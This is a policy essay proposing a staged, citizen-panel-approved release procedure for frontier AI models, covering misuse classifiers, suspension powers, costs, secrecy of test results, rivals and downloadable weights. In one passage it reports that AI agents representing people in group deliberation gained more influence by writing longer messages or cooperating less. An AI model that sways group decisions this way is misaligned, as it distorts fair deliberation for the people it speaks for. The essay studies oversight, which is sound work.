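The people who could repair the flaws should get the model before the people who could exploit them. From week 17, only 500 hospitals, water companies and software maintainers have access. From week 23, the company adds 10,000 customers whose identities it has checked. Anyone can buy access from week 29 if the earlier stages go well.

A trial with no serious attacks is only limited evidence that a wider release would be safe. When nothing bad happens in *n* cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. If none of the 10,000 customers uses the model for a serious attack, the rate among similar customers is probably below 3 in 10,000. Among 10 million customers, that rate could mean as many as 3,000 attackers. Criminals are also less likely to sign up while the company is checking identities, so they may make up a larger share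 of the general public.

Each stage should therefore depend on a result as well as a date. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, improve. The authority could adopt the same condition but set the score the classifiers must reach and have an outside team measure it.

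Company monitors can see what users ask the model to do, but they may not see what happens to a hospital afterwards. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes ways for members of the public to report problems with AI systems already in use, and argues that democratic legitimacy depends partly on people's ability to revoke consent. To allow revocation, any 34 panel members could recall the panel for another vote, because 34 votes could have blocked the initial release.

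The monitoring body can suspend the model as soon as the company breaks a condition the panel set. The authority, not the company, decides when to switch the model on again. Fines alone would do little. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy. A company that earned $100 million a month from a model would earn back the maximum fine for one violation in about seven hours.

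A sudden suspension could also expose hospitals to attack if they have come to rely on the model for their defences. The permit could let the first 500 organisations keep their access during a suspension, unless the danger comes from the model's own behaviour.

### The calendar and the bill

The authority decides after 16 weeks (112 days), which is 22 to 52 days longer than the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei proposed. Access goes on sale to everyone only after 28 weeks. The process is still quick compared with Bana, where the team and the villagers spent more than six months on the decision procedure alone.

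The two delays differ in that Amodei's wait would slow work on the next model but would not in itself delay a sale. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for its own models, and that Amodei says this may lengthen.

Suppose a company builds five models in a row. The release procedure makes each one reach the general public 28 weeks later, but these delays do not accumulate, because the company can train the next model in the meantime. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days before each model helps to build its successor would apply four times. It could delay the fifth model by up to 240 to 360 days, though the real delay would be shorter because engineers and older models would keep working. A country therefore needs Amodei's wait if it is worried about AI improving itself too fast, the release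 procedure if it is worried about criminals misusing a model, and both if it has both concerns.

A standing pool of trained panel members could shorten the procedure. With a map and an information body already in place, the authority might decide after about ten weeks, and the panel could meet during Amodei's wait. However, members who served for years might grow close to the companies they judged. AI tools could also save time by translating and summarising. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) finds that such tools can work in carefully designed settings, but that the evidence does not yet show they work reliably elsewhere.

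The procedure would probably cost $3 million to $8 million, including a year of monitoring.

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for the panel | $0.5 million | $1.1 million | 6,000 member-hours at $90 to $180 |
| Members' pay | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | The same hours at $40 to $80 |
| Survey | $0.1 million | $0.6 million | 2,925 answers at $21 to $210 |
| Independent information | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | Assumed |
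| Monitoring for one year | $2 million | $5 million | 10 to 25 investigators at $200,000 each |

Only two of these figures rest on measured costs: $180 of staff time for each hour a person spent in a studio, and $21 for each waiting-room survey. Both come from the sedative trial that Lewis and colleagues described. The low figure for the panel assumes that larger groups need half as much staff time per member, and the high figure for the survey assumes that random samples cost ten times as much as waiting-room surveys. The other rates are guesses.

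The delay would cost the company far more. If the model would earn $100 million a month, the first 16 weeks of delay would postpone about $370 million of sales, and rivals might take some of them. Hospitals would also wait longer for a tool that could protect them, so the staged release starts with them.

### Details too dangerous to share

A panel cannot judge a risk it knows nothing about, but a full account of how the model breaks into hospital systems would help criminals do the same. The authority can mostly solve this problem by publishing the test results and keeping the methods secret. Panel members need to know that the model broke into 40 of 50 copies of hospital systems, but not how. Five members with security clearance could read the full test reports and tell the others whether the public account was fair. An independent judge should rule on anything the company wants to withhold,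 because companies also have reasons to hide results that embarrass them, such as the heart attacks in Northfield's earlier trial of PolyHeme.

AI agents could also read the confidential information on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that interview a person and then speak for that person in a group discussion. They suggest that such agents could help people contribute to decisions that rely on information companies and governments cannot readily share. In their experiment, 746 people took part in dividing a budget between AI safety priorities. Participants preferred having their own agent to giving their views to a single AI model, but most preferred to join the discussion themselves.

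The agents did not have equal influence. In a separate experiment with simulated people, an agent moved the group's decision closer to the wishes of the person it represented when it was told to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later or were built on one company's model also had more influence. A member who knew how to instruct an agent would therefore have an advantage. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which builds frontier models, and no developer should supply the agents that judge its own product. Members could use agents to prepare, but should vote themselves.

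Secrecy remains a problem for some risks, such as biological weapons, where even naming the ability that worries the company might help an attacker know where to look. Most of the panel would then have to trust five colleagues, and the public the whole panel.

### Rivals that do not ask

If a company waits 16 weeks, a competitor may release a similar model in week three. According to Constantin, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One company can hardly be expected to run the whole procedure alone, so the law should require it of every company whose model passes the same tests.

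Some companies instead measure their risk against their competitors'. This makes some sense, because if criminals can already buy an equally capable model, keeping another one off the market prevents less harm. But Stelling and colleagues warn that the practice could weaken standards across the industry. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the accepted risk more than doubles after eight releases, even though no single release raises it by more than 10%. The panel should see both the total risk and how much this release would add, and the authority should not raise its limit when a rival releases a riskier model.

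A national law does not bind foreign companies. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. The procedure's 28 weeks before general sale would use up roughly half to all of that lead in released products, though not in research. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he still argues that companies must slow down enough to be safe. A country with a long lead could follow this procedure and stay ahead, but one that is behind, or believes it is, may refuse to adopt it. No national panel can solve that problem. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose is meant to help, but it does not yet exist.

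### Models that nobody can recall

If the company publishes the model for download, the last three steps largely fail, because the company cannot limit later stages to checked customers, see how people use their copies or switch the copies off. The panel and the authority would therefore have to get the decision right the first time.

The risk from a downloadable model also lasts longer. The company could withdraw a hosted model after a bad first year, but copies of a downloadable one would remain a risk for as long as they were useful to attackers. At 1 in 500 a year, the chance of at least one such attack over ten years is 1 − 0.998^10, or about 2%. Better defences might lower the yearly risk, and people who modify the model might raise it.

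The authority could require a year of hosted use before publication, and tests on a version with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. These rules would catch dangers that appear early, but not a new harmful use that somebody finds in the model's third year. If a model could contribute to mass deaths, nothing can adequately replace the power to stop its use, so the authority should refuse publication.

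### People abroad and people not yet born

The panel represents one country, but an attacker can use the model against a hospital anywhere. Foreign hospital associations and governments could submit evidence but not vote, and the procedure could require the authority to answer their evidence as it answers the panel. Giving every affected country seats would make the panel fairer, but a country of 50 million is unlikely to let foreigners decide what its companies may sell.

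Victims should at least keep their right to compensation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. The panel's approval should not protect them either. Its members can agree to a release on the country's behalf, but they cannot give up an injured patient's right to sue, and certainly not a foreign patient's.

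The panel cannot consult people who do not yet exist. One member could speak for them, but would have to guess what they want. Leaving them able to change the decision is more useful. For example, the permit for a hosted model could expire after 12 months unless a new panel renews it. This would protect future people fairly well from a company's mistake, but hardly at all from a model whose weights have been published.

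### Who pays for the panel

If the company hires the people who run the panel, they have a reason to please the company. Participants in the gene drive workshop faced the same problem and did not resolve it. Thizy and colleagues report that outside money for an independent evaluation may be scarce, and that an evaluation the project pays for may not look independent.

AI companies can afford to fund the panels. Each company pays the authority a fixed levy before its tests begin, and the authority hires the staff. The levy is the same whether the panel approves or refuses. The authority should change contractors after every two or three panels, because a contractor that expected years of work from the authority might learn which answers it liked.

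This moves the danger of capture but does not remove it. A government that wants to win a race with another country may appoint an authority that approves everything. Judges, a free press and a published comparison of the panel's reasons with the authority's reply would make this easier to detect, but they would not be enough if the government controlled the courts and the press.

Independent monitors can also lose people's trust. The workshop's participants warned that outside monitoring may look like a legal exercise for somebody else's benefit, and may suggest that the community's own observations do not count. They wanted researchers to agree on the monitoring with the community. The panel should therefore help choose the monitors and receive their reports directly.

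### What carries over to frontier AI

| Practice | Does it transfer? | Reason, or what has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the decision procedure beforehand | As it stands | It keeps a developer from choosing the voting rule that suits it |
| Giving written reasons for a refusal to other reviewers | As it stands | A company cannot quietly look for a more lenient country |
| Setting stopping rules before the start | As it stands | Companies are bad judges of their own accidents |
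| Reporting results to the people exposed | As it stands | An outside body should write the report |
| Mapping the affected community | If changed | Routes of harm replace distance from a release site |
| Testing understanding before a decision | If changed | The test needs a published pass mark and questions about what nobody knows |
| Community agreement | If changed | A panel chosen by lot and a public authority replace village representatives |
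| Community surveys | If changed | Each exposed group needs its own sample |
| Staged trials | If changed | Early users are not typical, and the stages fail for downloadable models |
| Data monitoring committees | If changed | They need to investigate single incidents and have the power to order a stop |
| Waiving consent because of an emergency | No | The people exposed can answer, and competition creates most of the urgency |
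| Individual opt-outs | No | Refusing to use a model does not protect anyone from its other users |
| A meeting of the whole community | No | Too many people are exposed, in too many countries |
| Consent after the event | No | It cannot undo a large attack or recall a published model |
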